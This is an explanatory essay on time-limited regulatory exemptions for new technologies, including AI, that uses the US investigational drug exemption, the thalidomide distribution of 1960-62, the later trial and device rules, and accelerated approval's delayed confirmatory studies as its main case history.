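# Time-limited permission to deploy AI before the rules are settled

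## What a conditional exemption is and why regulators grant one

Regulators usually have to decide about a new technology before anyone knows much about its effects. They can refuse it, leave it alone, or grant a conditional exemption. A conditional exemption is permission to operate without meeting a normal legal requirement, for a limited time and under stated conditions, while evidence comes in. American drug law has included such an exemption since 1938, and regulators have since applied the idea to drones, driverless cars, financial products and AI systems.

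If regulators wait until the evidence is complete, a technology becomes harder to change as it spreads. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his argument that early on, a government can still steer a technology but knows too little about "its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. His best-known line, which appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" and goes on to say that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

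*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, accepts that a technology's effects show only after people have built it into products and adjusted their habits to it, and that by then many of them have a stake in keeping it. But it argues that industrial democracies have still controlled many technological risks well, mostly where the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. A new engine, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists know how to measure. The record is worse for technologies with diffuse, ill-defined uses, and the article counts artificial intelligence among them. The term covers many activities with different risks, so a rule for AI in general can easily fail to address them.

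In AI policy, this bind is called the "evidence dilemma", a recurring theme of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed. According to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, citizens may come to harm if governments act too slowly, but governments risk bad policy if they act without technical understanding. The problem is sharpest for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time, because nobody has long experience with them.

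Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct. Genus and Stirling list several of his recommendations, including keeping options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and managing entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes too embedded to alter. A conditional exemption applies this advice to legal permission, because the regulator grants permission early and arranges in advance to be able to withdraw it.

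### Approval, non-enforcement and advice

Regulators grant full approval after finding that a product meets the legal standard, whereas they grant a conditional exemption before anyone can make that finding. A permanent exemption takes an activity out of the rule altogether. *Experimental Regulations for AI* (Ranchordás, 2021) reports that the European Union's draft AI law of April 2021 left spam filters outside its scope. This exclusion does not need to be renewed, and makers of spam filters do not have to provide data in return.

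Enforcement discretion is a regulator's announced choice not to enforce a rule that remains in force. It leaves a firm in a different legal position from an exemption, though the two may look the same to a customer. As the law professors Barron and Rakoff (2013) write in *In Defense of Big Waiver*, "waiver immunizes; nonenforcement merely looks the other way." A firm that relies on non-enforcement is still breaking the law. The agency can prosecute until the limitation period runs out, and every new violation restarts that period. American courts will not normally review an agency's decision to leave one violator alone, but Barron and Rakoff think even a single waiver should be open to review for its fit with the statute's purposes. The distinction is not always clear in practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, issues "no-action letters"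 that do not bind it, yet a court observed in 1983 that the commission had rarely acted against anyone who held one.

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, with or without relief from rules. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a guide for governments, treats a temporary waiver or similar flexibility as typical. *Experimental lawmaking in the EU* (Ranchordás, 2021) also counts programmes that provide only tailored guidance. France's data protection regulator runs one of these, which helps participants design for privacy while EU data protection law still applies to them in full. A programme contains an exemption only if a participant may lawfully do something that its competitors may not.

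A waiver changes what the law requires, so a regulator generally needs statutory authority to grant one. Ranchordás wants the statute to state which provisions a regulator may set aside, on what conditions and for how long; the OECD calls such a provision an experimentation clause. American waiver powers vary greatly in scope. Barron and Rakoff use "little waiver" for authority to deal with the odd case, such as the Secretary of Agriculture's power to let exporters ship uninspected grain in an emergency. "Big waiver" lets an agency displace a statute's central provisions, as the Department of Education did when it replaced core requirements of the No Child Left Behind Act, the federal school-testing law. Some waiver powers also let the agency impose requirements on the applicant that are not in the statute, and a conditional exemption depends on this authority.

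### The six parts of an exemption

Uber and Lyft drivers carried passengers in private cars, which brought the companies into conflict with rules meant for taxis. In 2014 and 2015, several American states and cities responded with temporary permissions. Ranchordás (2016), in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, collected these small, well-documented cases as examples of what she calls experimental regulation, which departs from existing law for a fixed period, applies to a limited group or territory, and ends in an evaluation.

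A limited scope means the permission covers only some users, places or uses. In one of her examples, a regulator authorises a platform for sharing electricity in a few neighbourhoods of Washington, D.C., and observes the results. The limit caps how many people a mistake can hurt. It also leaves everyone else as a comparison group, provided that the people in the trial resemble those outside it. A trial with only a handful of enthusiasts would limit the harm but teach the regulator little, because they may not resemble other users.

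A compensating safeguard is a protection that the regulator requires in place of the one it waived. Colorado's temporary rules for Uber and Lyft required health exams for drivers and inspections of their cars. For other products, the safeguard may be human review of a machine's decisions, a cap on users, or insurance.

A learning condition is a duty to collect and hand over evidence that will help decide what happens when the exemption ends. Virginia's August 2014 agreement with the two companies gave the state data on their operations while it worked on a lasting law. In medicine, learning can be the whole purpose of the permission. Investigational use means using an unapproved product on people to find out whether it is safe and works. A confirmatory study is one that a company promises when it gets early permission, to show whether the permission was right. Ranchordás asks regulators to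 set and publish the evaluation criteria beforehand, which matters because a firm with a growing business can interpret almost any data as encouraging.

Under a disclosure condition, the holder must tell users, the regulator or the public that the product is unproven, how it performs and what has gone wrong. A ride-hailing company might have to tell passengers, before they book, that the driver holds no taxi licence. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its recommendation *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) urges agencies to make disclosures of their own by publishing written reasons for individual waivers where law and privacy permit.

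The permission lapses on its expiry date unless the regulator renews or replaces it. In March 2015, Palm Beach County in Florida let Uber keep operating through September without paying county fees or following the local vehicle-for-hire rules. A short term can discourage investment. American tax credits for renewable energy ran for three years at a time, but a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop, so doubt about renewal slowed the investment that the credits were supposed to encourage. The length of the term also affects which harms come to light. Ranchordás points out that direct discrimination by an AI system may bring complaints at once, whereas subtler, indirect discrimination can take far longer to show. A six-month trial could therefore end before anyone notices that a system is biased.

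Suspending an exemption stops the permitted activity for a time, while revoking it ends the permission. In Nevada, a district court suspended Uber's and Lyft's services while the state's transportation authority drafted permanent rules. A well-drafted exemption lets the regulator itself suspend or revoke the permission and names the events that will lead it to do so, because a company with customers and investors is likely to fight an improvised order.

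### A missing standard and a misfitting one

Regulators grant exemptions for two different reasons, which people often confuse. The first is that lawmakers wrote the existing standard for something else. Taxi rules predate satellite navigation, booking platforms and passenger ratings. Aviation law was written for aircraft with a pilot on board, and in February 2015 the US aviation regulator proposed that operators of small drones pass a knowledge test every 24 months instead of earning a private pilot's licence. AI will produce many such mismatches because legislators had human failings in mind, such as Ranchordás's examples of an official who steers a contract to a relative and a tax officer who miscalculates at the end of a long day. Software does not get tired, but it can repeat the same error across a whole population.

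A rule that fits a case poorly still shows the regulator what the legislature wanted to protect. The applicant can try to show that its substitute protects the same thing equally well, and ACUS recommends that agencies consider waivers on that basis. Barron and Rakoff make the related point that Congress guides an agency more closely by telling it to do something as effective as a detailed statute than by telling it to do something effective. If an agency keeps granting the same waiver, the problem is probably the rule, and ACUS advises the agency to consider rewriting it.

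In other cases, no standard exists for how safe the product must be or how to measure its safety. The law may still block the product, for instance by banning everything of its type that lacks approval, but lifting the ban leaves the regulator with no standard to judge it by. The regulator then has to use the learning condition to help develop the standard as well as to check the firm against it. For technologies that are still immature, Ranchordás offers another option, a "sunrise clause", which brings a rule into force only after a set date and once specified conditions hold.

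Regulators grant bad permissions when they confuse a missing standard with a rule that fits poorly. A regulator that treats a missing standard as a poor fit will waive some paperwork and discover later that nothing was measuring the risk. One that makes the opposite mistake will discard protections it could have kept by making a small change to the rule.

### Arguments over temporary permission

The main argument for conditional exemptions is that some evidence comes only from real use. Ranchordás argues that studies and consultations before a rule takes effect leave its consequences uncertain, and that regulators have trouble compelling firms to produce information, which firms tend to share more readily through repeated contact. An exemption also lets people benefit from the product while regulators gather evidence. Citing the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar, Ranchordás notes that even opponents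 of temporary legislation acknowledge that it helps assess the risks of a new policy.

Barron and Rakoff defend waivers by arguing that a legislature will be more willing to write specific rules if it knows an agency can correct its mistakes. They add that when Congress is gridlocked, a waiver may be the only way to update an outdated statute. They acknowledge the danger that Congress will claim credit for a law it expects someone else to nullify. *A Better Defense of Big Waiver*, a rejoinder, calls their reasoning misguided, though its title suggests that the dispute is over how to justify waivers. Barron and Rakoff's argument supports giving agencies the power to waive, but it does not establish that any particular trial on the public is safe.

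The first objections concern safety. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and spread across everyone. An exemption can widen that gap, since the firm can sell from the first day while the public bears risks the trial has not yet revealed. American doctors gave patients thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, under an exemption for investigational drugs. Ranchordás reports a warning about sandboxes from the law professor Saule Omarova that the criteria for judging a test may fail to capture the risks to consumers, and that a product can do well among a few supervised users and still be unfit for general release.

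Ranchordás recommends the method for fast-changing sectors, such as ride-hailing, that need not seriously harm public health or safety if firms meet adequate requirements. *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly argues that letting a technology grow and cleaning up afterwards works only if the damage is reversible and involves no sudden collapse. For powerful AI, the method's suitability depends largely on whether regulators will be able to notice and undo the harms.

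The other objection is that temporary permissions become permanent. Ranchordás recounts that American states passed many sunset clauses in the 1970s and 1980s to clear out obsolete programmes and agencies, but legislatures then repeatedly reauthorised most of them. France's Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, reviewed French legal experiments in 2019 and found that officials had cut some short and extended them to everyone before the evaluation. The Collingridge dilemma explains part of this, because by the expiry date the exempted product has users and employees, which makes it harder to refuse renewal. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) remarks in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* that empirical studies of temporary laws are scarce, so it is hard to say how often temporary permissions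 become permanent.

Courts can object when a regulator keeps renewing an exemption without evaluating it. In 1975 a federal appeals court in Washington faulted the Federal Power Commission for repeatedly extending an experiment with advance payments for natural gas without a meaningful review of the results, and sent the case back for more evidence. Ranchordás concludes from the case that a regulator may depart from an experiment's findings but must then explain its decision more fully. Repeated renewal without evaluation also makes an exemption harder to defend legally, because competitors who must still obey the ordinary rule can complain of unequal treatment. Advocate General Maduro, an adviser to the EU's highest court, addressed that complaint in the *Arcelor Atlantique* case. He reasoned that a trial has to treat some people differently, and that the law can accept this as long as the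 trial is transitory and follows objective criteria.

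## The investigational drug exemption and thalidomide, 1938 to 1976

The American exemption for investigational drugs began in 1938 as a single sentence in a statute. For 24 years, companies could supply unapproved drugs to doctors without telling the regulator who had them, and doctors could give them to patients without saying the drugs were experimental. Most of the exemption's present conditions were added in 1962 and 1963, after one company used it to distribute thalidomide across the country.

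Congress passed the 1938 law after a company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine for bacterial infections, without testing it on animals or people. The solvent was a poison related to antifreeze, and the product killed more than 100 people. According to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, could act against the product only because the word "elixir" wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

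Under the U.S. *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), a company had to file an application with evidence of safety before it could ship a new drug across state lines. If the government did nothing, the application took effect on the sixtieth day. Officials could postpone that date to at most 180 days after filing, and they could refuse an application whose safety tests were inadequate. But a company had to ship a drug to doctors to test it, which it could not do without an application already based on tests. Section 505(i) therefore required the Secretary of Agriculture, who then oversaw the FDA, to exempt drugs "intended solely for investigational use by experts qualified by scientific training and experience".

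Congress set no limit on how many experts could receive a drug or how many patients could take it. It also did not require anyone to report the results or tell patients that the drug was unapproved. The Secretary could suspend an application in effect if the drug proved unsafe, but the Act had no similar procedure for suspending an exemption.

The FDA could have supplied the missing conditions by regulation, but Junod finds that it did not use its authority to regulate trials until 1961. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, companies could distribute an investigational drug freely to qualified investigators as long as they labelled it as investigational. William Goodrich, once the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that before 1961 a company would leave samples with a doctor and later send the FDA a letter in which the doctor wrote that eight patients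 had taken the drug and "got along fine".

### How Richardson-Merrell distributed thalidomide

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell, a drug company in Cincinnati, applied to sell thalidomide in the United States under the name Kevadon. Chemie Grünenthal, the West German company that developed the drug, was already selling it as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The FDA assigned the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be an easy case.

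Kelsey and two colleagues found the application incomplete. It contained about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. Each time Richardson-Merrell resubmitted, the reviewers replied within sixty days to keep the drug from being approved by default. In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linking thalidomide to nerve damage, and asked what the drug might do to a fetus exposed for months. The company had studied the drug's use only in late pregnancy.

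The refusal kept Kevadon out of pharmacies but did not affect the exemption. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant. HeinOnline's *The Thalidomide Tragedy* (2026), drawing on a 1963 Senate hearing, gives an estimate that more than 3,700 of the patients were women of childbearing age. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster*, a news report of the period, puts the exact number of doctors at 1,231, after earlier estimates of around 100. If EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment* is right, no earlier drug had gone to more than 200 physicians in this way.

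The company had given the FDA the names of only thirty or forty investigators. Kelsey thought her own request was partly to blame. She had asked about doctors with patients on the drug for several months, which gave the company a reason to leave out the rest. Its sales staff told those other doctors that approval was close and that they did not need to bother much with records. *The Story of Thalidomide in the U.S., Told Through Documents* (New York Times, 2020) describes 1962 FDA memos in which officials began to conclude that the company had illegally promoted the drug before approval. One official wrote that the company had helped researchers with their articles almost to the point of ghostwriting them.

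Doctors learned very little from the programme, despite the number of patients involved. One of the company's investigators in the United States delivered deformed babies, but nobody connected the deformities with the drug. A German researcher, H. Weicker, wrote to American hospitals asking whether they had seen a rise in such births, and only Cincinnati reported cases. Weicker wrongly believed that thalidomide was on general sale in the United States, so he reasoned that if it caused the deformities, they would have appeared all over the country, and he discounted the Cincinnati cases. Accurate public information about who was taking the drug might have led him to the opposite conclusion. Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia identified the danger in 1961 by questioning mothers and observing births.

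### Why the recall took eight months

On 29 November 1961, Chemie Grünenthal told Richardson-Merrell that it was withdrawing thalidomide in Germany because of the reported birth defects. Joseph Murray, Richardson-Merrell's contact with the FDA, telephoned Kelsey the next day, and the company promised to suspend its trials until it knew more. In December it warned the doctors named in its application. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* puts their number at 37. More than 1,100 other doctors who had the drug received no warning that month, and Kelsey had no reason to think they existed.

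The company wrote to the remaining doctors in February or March 1962 (Kelsey's account gives both dates). According to The New York Times, the company was still telling doctors that there was no "positive proof" against the drug. It withdrew its application on 8 March. The FDA learned of a second, wider mailing and suspected that some doctors had missed the first. On 6 April Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had spent six weeks examining cases in Germany, showed Kelsey her photographs and case histories. Five days later the FDA demanded a complete list of recipients, which arrived on 25 April.

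On 20 July, almost eight months after Murray's telephone call, the company told the head of the FDA that its recall was complete. The agency sent inspectors to question every doctor anyway. Some doctors were on holiday, and others denied having given out the drug or refused to talk. On 1 August President Kennedy told American women to check their medicine cabinets. The FDA had never approved the drug, so it had no approval to withdraw. Until April, only the company knew which doctors held the tablets, and many of those doctors could not have traced their patients.

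Kelsey recalled 17 affected children born in the United States, about half of them to mothers who had obtained thalidomide overseas. Tantibanchachai attributes all 17 to the trial, but Kelsey took part in the inquiry, so her division of the cases is more likely to be right. The total is probably too low, since the FDA's method could not find miscarriages or stillbirths. The FDA also dropped some cases that would not help a prosecution, including one in which a man passed his tablets to his pregnant daughter. Scientific American's *Wonder Drug Explores Thalidomide's Secret History and Harms in the U.S* presents research by the journalist Jennifer Vanderbes, who puts the number of people harmed at no less than ten times the original count.

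In July 1963 the FDA referred 24 alleged violations by Richardson-Merrell to the Department of Justice. The department declined to prosecute in September 1964, wrongly counting only one malformed baby in its letter. Someone wrote "Not correct" in the margin of the FDA's copy, but the decision stood. A conviction for a first offence without intent to defraud would have carried at most a year in prison and a $1,000 fine under the 1938 Act.

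### The conditions of 1962 and 1963

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to pass a drug bill. After the *Washington Post* published the thalidomide story in July 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments within three months. The amendments ended approval by default and required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. The amendments and FDA regulations that took effect in 1963 also overhauled the investigational exemption.

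A company must now notify the FDA before it gives a new drug to anyone. The notice, called an IND (investigational new drug), describes the drug's chemistry and manufacture and the results of animal tests. The company must add the names of new investigators as they join and send a progress report at least once a year. With Kevadon, the FDA had learned the names of more than 1,000 doctors only after the company withdrew its application.

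The notice must also contain a protocol, a written plan stating who will run the trial, where, and on what kind of patients. Investigators sign a commitment to supervise the work themselves and keep records of the patients and the drug. They may not pass the drug on to other investigators. Doctors with Kevadon samples had shared them with colleagues and families without a plan for learning from the results.

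Senator Jacob Javits of New York added the requirement of patient consent at the last minute. The 1962 text let investigators skip consent where they thought getting it was "not feasible" or against the patient's interests, an exception that the FDA later narrowed. Congress wanted to prevent a repeat of thalidomide, where the FDA's survey of doctors had found that many mothers had not known the drug was experimental and that some doctors had not understood this either.

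Investigators have to report adverse effects to the company, which must tell the FDA immediately about severe or alarming ones. Murray had read the *British Medical Journal* letter on nerve damage at about the same time as Kelsey, and spoke to her by telephone several times without mentioning it.

The FDA also gained the power to stop a trial. In November 1961 it had left Richardson-Merrell to decide which doctors to warn and how strongly.

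Enforcing these conditions took staff and inspections. Kelsey became head of the branch that reviewed INDs, with twelve or thirteen physicians to handle an initial two or three hundred notices. By the mid-1970s companies and doctors were filing between 600 and 900 a year. In the mid-1960s companies distributed another experimental drug, DMSO (dimethyl sulfoxide), to large numbers of investigators, and the FDA again learned who they were only afterwards. When its staff compared investigators' records with the reports that companies had submitted, they found serious discrepancies and some falsification. The agency began to bar such investigators from receiving experimental drugs. In 1967 it set up a unit to inspect trial sites, because it could not tell from the companies' reports alone whether they matched the patients' records.

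### A drug trial under the present rules

Part 312 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the current version of the exemption. A company files an IND and may begin the trial after 30 days if the FDA does not object. As in 1938, the FDA can give permission by not objecting, but that permission now covers only the trial the company has described. The wait gives officials time to read the animal results before the first patient takes the drug. At Kefauver's hearings, the pharmacologist Louis Lasagna had complained that some companies skipped animal toxicity tests to save time and money, so their drugs were first tested on patients.

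An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also approve the protocol and keep the trial under review. At least one member must have no other tie to the institution. The FDA first required these boards for research on people in institutions. Its inspectors had found inadequate equipment and staff in prisons where drug companies ran trials, and prisoners could not easily refuse to take part.

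Human testing then usually proceeds in three phases. In the first, researchers give the drug to roughly 20 to 80 people to study how the body handles it and what side effects appear at increasing doses. In the second, they test whether it works in patients with the disease, usually no more than a few hundred. In the third, they give it to several hundred to several thousand people to weigh its benefits against its risks. Researchers give the drug to more people only after gathering evidence from a smaller group. Richardson-Merrell gave thalidomide to about 20,000 people without first studying its effects in early pregnancy.

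If a patient suffers a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, the company must report it to the FDA and every investigator within 15 days. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the company must tell the FDA within seven days. The duty to tell every investigator addresses the failure of December 1961, when most of the doctors who had thalidomide received no warning.

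The FDA suspends a trial by issuing a clinical hold, an order to delay the trial or stop it if it is under way. The grounds include an unreasonable risk of serious harm, unqualified investigators and too little information to judge the danger. In later phases, the FDA can also stop a trial whose design clearly cannot meet its objectives. Officials may impose a hold by telephone, and the company cannot resume the trial until the FDA agrees. A hold for missing information would have been appropriate when Kelsey was asking for data on pregnancy and doctors were still handing out thalidomide tablets.

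An IND has no fixed expiry date. The FDA may declare it inactive if no patients have joined a trial for two years or if all its trials have been on hold for one year. It may end an IND that has been inactive for five years. If a drug poses an immediate and substantial danger, the agency can end the exemption at once. The rules also forbid a company to prolong a trial once it has enough data to apply for approval, because otherwise it could keep supplying the drug without ever facing a decision on approval.

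eCFR's *Labeling of an investigational new drug* requires the package to carry the words "Caution: New Drug—Limited by Federal (or United States) law to investigational use" and bars the label from presenting the drug as safe or effective for the purpose under study. EBSCO reports that most thalidomide patients received containers labeled only with dosage instructions. A warning on the manufacturer's package does little for a patient whose doctor repackages the tablets, so the label cannot replace consent.

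### The device exemption of 1976

Until 1976, American companies could sell most medical devices without approval. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive placed in the womb, injured thousands of women in the early 1970s before its maker stopped selling it. Congress then gave the FDA authority to review devices before sale, with an exemption for trials like the one for drugs. The FDA now applies the same law to medical AI. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) calls this a mistake because Congress wrote the law for physical objects.

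Part 812 of the same title divides experimental devices by risk. A significant-risk device could seriously harm the patient, as many implants and life-sustaining devices could. Its maker needs approval from an ethics board and must also apply to the FDA and wait up to 30 days. For a device without significant risk, such as a simple external sensor, the maker needs only the board's approval, but it must still label the device, obtain consent, monitor the trial and keep records. This division saves FDA staff from spending as much effort on a skin sensor as on a heart valve. Because a maker has an interest in calling its device low-risk, the board reviews that judgement and the FDA can overrule it.

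Investigators have ten working days to report an unanticipated serious effect to the maker and the board. The maker then has ten working days to inform the FDA, all the boards and the other investigators. If it concludes that the effect poses an unreasonable risk, it must stop the affected part of the trial within five working days of that conclusion and within 15 working days of first hearing about the effect. The 15-day limit prevents a company from avoiding the decision by continuing to investigate, as Richardson-Merrell did in the winter of 1961 while it waited for proof.

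The FDA can withdraw its approval if the maker breaks the rules, conceals or misstates a material fact, or fails to answer a request for information. It can also do so if the science is poor, the monitoring is inadequate, or there is evidence that the risks outweigh the expected benefits and knowledge. Normally the maker can ask for a hearing first, but the FDA may act immediately if the danger to public health is unreasonable. Under the statute, as published by the LSU Law Center, the device also counts as "adulterated", and is therefore illegal to ship, if the maker or any one investigator breaks a requirement of the exemption. A company therefore cannot disclaim responsibility for a careless doctor, as Richardson-Merrell could when its doctors kept no records.

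### The ban on selling an experiment

Both sets of rules forbid companies from promoting an experimental product as safe or effective, or test-marketing it. Richardson-Merrell had used its investigation to familiarise doctors with a brand it hoped to have on sale by Christmas. A company that profits from a trial also has less reason to finish it.

To charge patients in a trial, a drug company needs written permission from the FDA. It must show that it could not run the trial without charging because of the drug's extraordinary cost, and it may recover only its direct costs. A device maker may charge enough to recover the costs of research and development as well as manufacturing and handling. Research costs are much easier to inflate than the cost of making one more device, so a device maker can more easily run a business under the name of a trial.

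Some clinics have sold unproven treatments as research without using the exemption. In 2017 ophthalmologists reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that three women had suffered severe vision loss after a Florida clinic injected cells from their own fat into both eyes. Each had paid $5,000. Some of the women had found the clinic through ClinicalTrials.gov, the federal register of trials, where a listing does not mean that the FDA has reviewed the study. Such clinics argued that a patient's own cells are not a drug. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2021 in a case against a Florida company, but by then such clinics had been operating for years.

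Research can also fall outside the rules without any attempt at fraud. After a volunteer died in a study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001, *FDA says off-the-shelf should be on the record* reported that federal protections for research subjects covered only studies with federal funding or an IND. A privately funded study of a chemical that nobody classed as an investigational drug needed no ethics board review. Strict conditions on an exemption therefore protect people only if the law makes it hard to experiment without the exemption.

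### Whether the rules cost more than they save

Critics argue that the 1962 amendments kept useful medicines from patients and raised prices, and that people should be free to take a safe drug without official proof that it works. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single-ingredient drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. Delaying a drug for years harms the patients it might have helped, who are harder to identify than the children harmed by thalidomide.

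Defenders reply that many of the earlier drugs were of little value. Expert witnesses told Kefauver's committee that most new products were no improvement on old ones, and a former medical director at the drug company Squibb remarked that manufacturers "market so many of their failures". This answers only part of the objection, because many of the products those witnesses criticised were combinations of existing drugs, which a count of new single-ingredient drugs leaves out. But a comparison of two periods cannot separate the law's effect from that of other changes in drug research. Much of the extra cost also came from having to prove that a drug works before selling it, a requirement that later programmes such as accelerated approval have relaxed. Notice, consent and reports of harm cost comparatively little, so the figures are a better argument against the standard for approval than against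 the conditions on the exemption.

Thalidomide's later history supports the defenders. Researchers found that it treats a painful complication of leprosy, and the FDA approved it for that use in 1998 under unusually strict conditions. Doctors and patients had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and take monthly pregnancy tests. Boston University's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program (Thalidomide Survey)* records no reported pregnancies among the 26,655 patients enrolled in its mandatory survey. Only about 1,600 (6%) were women who could become pregnant, and the survey relied on patients' own reports. Even so, more people took the drug than in Richardson-Merrell's programme, in which at least 207 patients were pregnant.

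AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies learned how their products worked because the FDA would not let them sell without evidence. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thinks this approach suits particular uses of AI better than the general models underneath them, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general model might cause. It also finds that the FDA's power is greatest before a product reaches the market and drops sharply afterwards. Thalidomide was difficult to recall even though the FDA had kept it off the market, because the tablets were already in doctors' offices and homes. A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can cut off every user at once, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, it has no list of who holds a copy and no way to take the copies back.

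## Early access to medicines on the promise of later proof, 1987 to 2026

The rules of 1962 and 1963 kept unproven drugs inside trials. In the 1980s people with AIDS objected that they would die before the trials finished. In 1987 the FDA began letting companies supply promising investigational drugs to seriously ill patients outside trials. It introduced accelerated approval in 1992, which lets a company sell a drug while still gathering proof that it helps. Congress added emergency use authorisation in 2004 for crises such as epidemics and biological attacks.

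Both regimes give the public a product early, and the evidence is supposed to follow. The FDA has been much quicker to end some of these permissions than others. It revoked its authorisation of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 after 11 weeks, but the pregnancy drug Makena stayed on sale for more than four years after its confirmatory study failed.

### Approval on a surrogate measure

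A company normally has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, or feel and function better. With a slow disease that can take many years, so accelerated approval lets the company rely on something it can measure sooner. This may be a surrogate measure, such as tumour size on a scan, which is used to predict a benefit but is not itself one. It may also be an early clinical event, such as the week of pregnancy in which a woman gives birth, used to predict the health of the baby. According to FDA's *Presentation by the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*, the early effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The agency also considers how serious the disease is and whether good treatments already exist.

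The company still needs substantial evidence that the drug has the early effect, but it remains uncertain whether that effect helps patients. For example, a drug can shrink a tumour and also damage the heart, and a scan of the tumour will not show the damage. The FDA therefore requires a confirmatory study, which the company usually carries out while the drug is on sale. If the study fails to verify the benefit, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

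Accelerated approval has no expiry date, so a drug stays on the market until somebody removes it, and a company with a doubtful drug can gain from a slow study. The law also does not cap the price or the number of patients, whereas a company testing an investigational drug needs permission to charge for it at all. AJMC (2025), a journal on managed care, lists full prices for potentially ineffective drugs as one of the pathway's problems.

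Patients depend on their doctors to explain how little is known. Jennifer Litton, a cancer specialist, advises doctors to describe what researchers measured, such as a shrinking tumour, and warns that "you shouldn't overpromise" (Medical Xpress, 2024).

### Late confirmatory studies

In 2022 the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), whose office audits the FDA, checked whether companies were completing the studies they had promised. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers all 278 applications that the FDA's drug centre approved by this route between 1992 and the end of 2021. It draws on the FDA's public database of promised studies and interviews with FDA staff. Of the 278 applications, 104 had incomplete studies. Of these 104, 35 (34%) had at least one study past its original completion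 date, and four had studies that were between five and nearly twelve years late.

The late applications make up 34% of those with unfinished studies and about one in eight of all 278 approvals. The auditors did not count studies that companies had finished after the deadline, so the true rate of missed deadlines is probably higher. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs behind the 35 late applications. Some of those drugs may well work, but the programmes paid for all of them before studies had confirmed which ones do.

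Most of the later research on this pathway has concentrated on cancer. According to the trade journal Pink Sheet, the FDA concluded that companies should aim to finish cancer studies two to four years after approval, based on a median of 3.1 years for studies that verified a benefit. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, who examined the timing of studies for drugs approved from 2012 to 2021, wrote that "drug manufacturers face few consequences for delays" (quoted in HCPLive).

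By the time of the audit, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of all accelerated approvals, and half of those withdrawals had come since January 2021. The FDA had probably started to press companies about old approvals that it had previously left alone, since so many drugs were unlikely to have begun failing at once in the programme's thirtieth year.

### Whether the cancer drugs helped

A company can finish its study on time and still leave doctors unsure whether patients benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one cancer, with at least five years of follow-up. It counted a drug as beneficial only if a confirmatory study showed longer survival or better quality of life. In 19 cases (41%) the study showed neither, according to the summary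 in Maestro Database (2024), and in seven (15%) there was no result yet. The remaining 20 (43%) showed a benefit.

The FDA's decisions were more favourable than these results. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that ten of the 46 approvals (22%) were withdrawn. Seven studies were still running, which leaves 29 approvals that the FDA had converted to regular approval. Since only 20 drugs had shown longer survival or better quality of life, at least nine gained regular approval without showing either. The researchers also examined 48 conversions and found that 29 (60%) relied on surrogate measures, so one surrogate was used to confirm another.

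Whether this is a failure depends on what should count as a benefit. The FDA often accepts an improvement in progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer growing, and there are reasonable arguments for doing so. In slow cancers, a survival study can last a decade. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which can hide a difference in survival. But a patient who has severe side effects and lives no longer may not feel helped by three more months of stable scans. Cliff's own view was less strict than the study's definition. "You want to see multiple endpoints pointed in the right direction," he told AACR.

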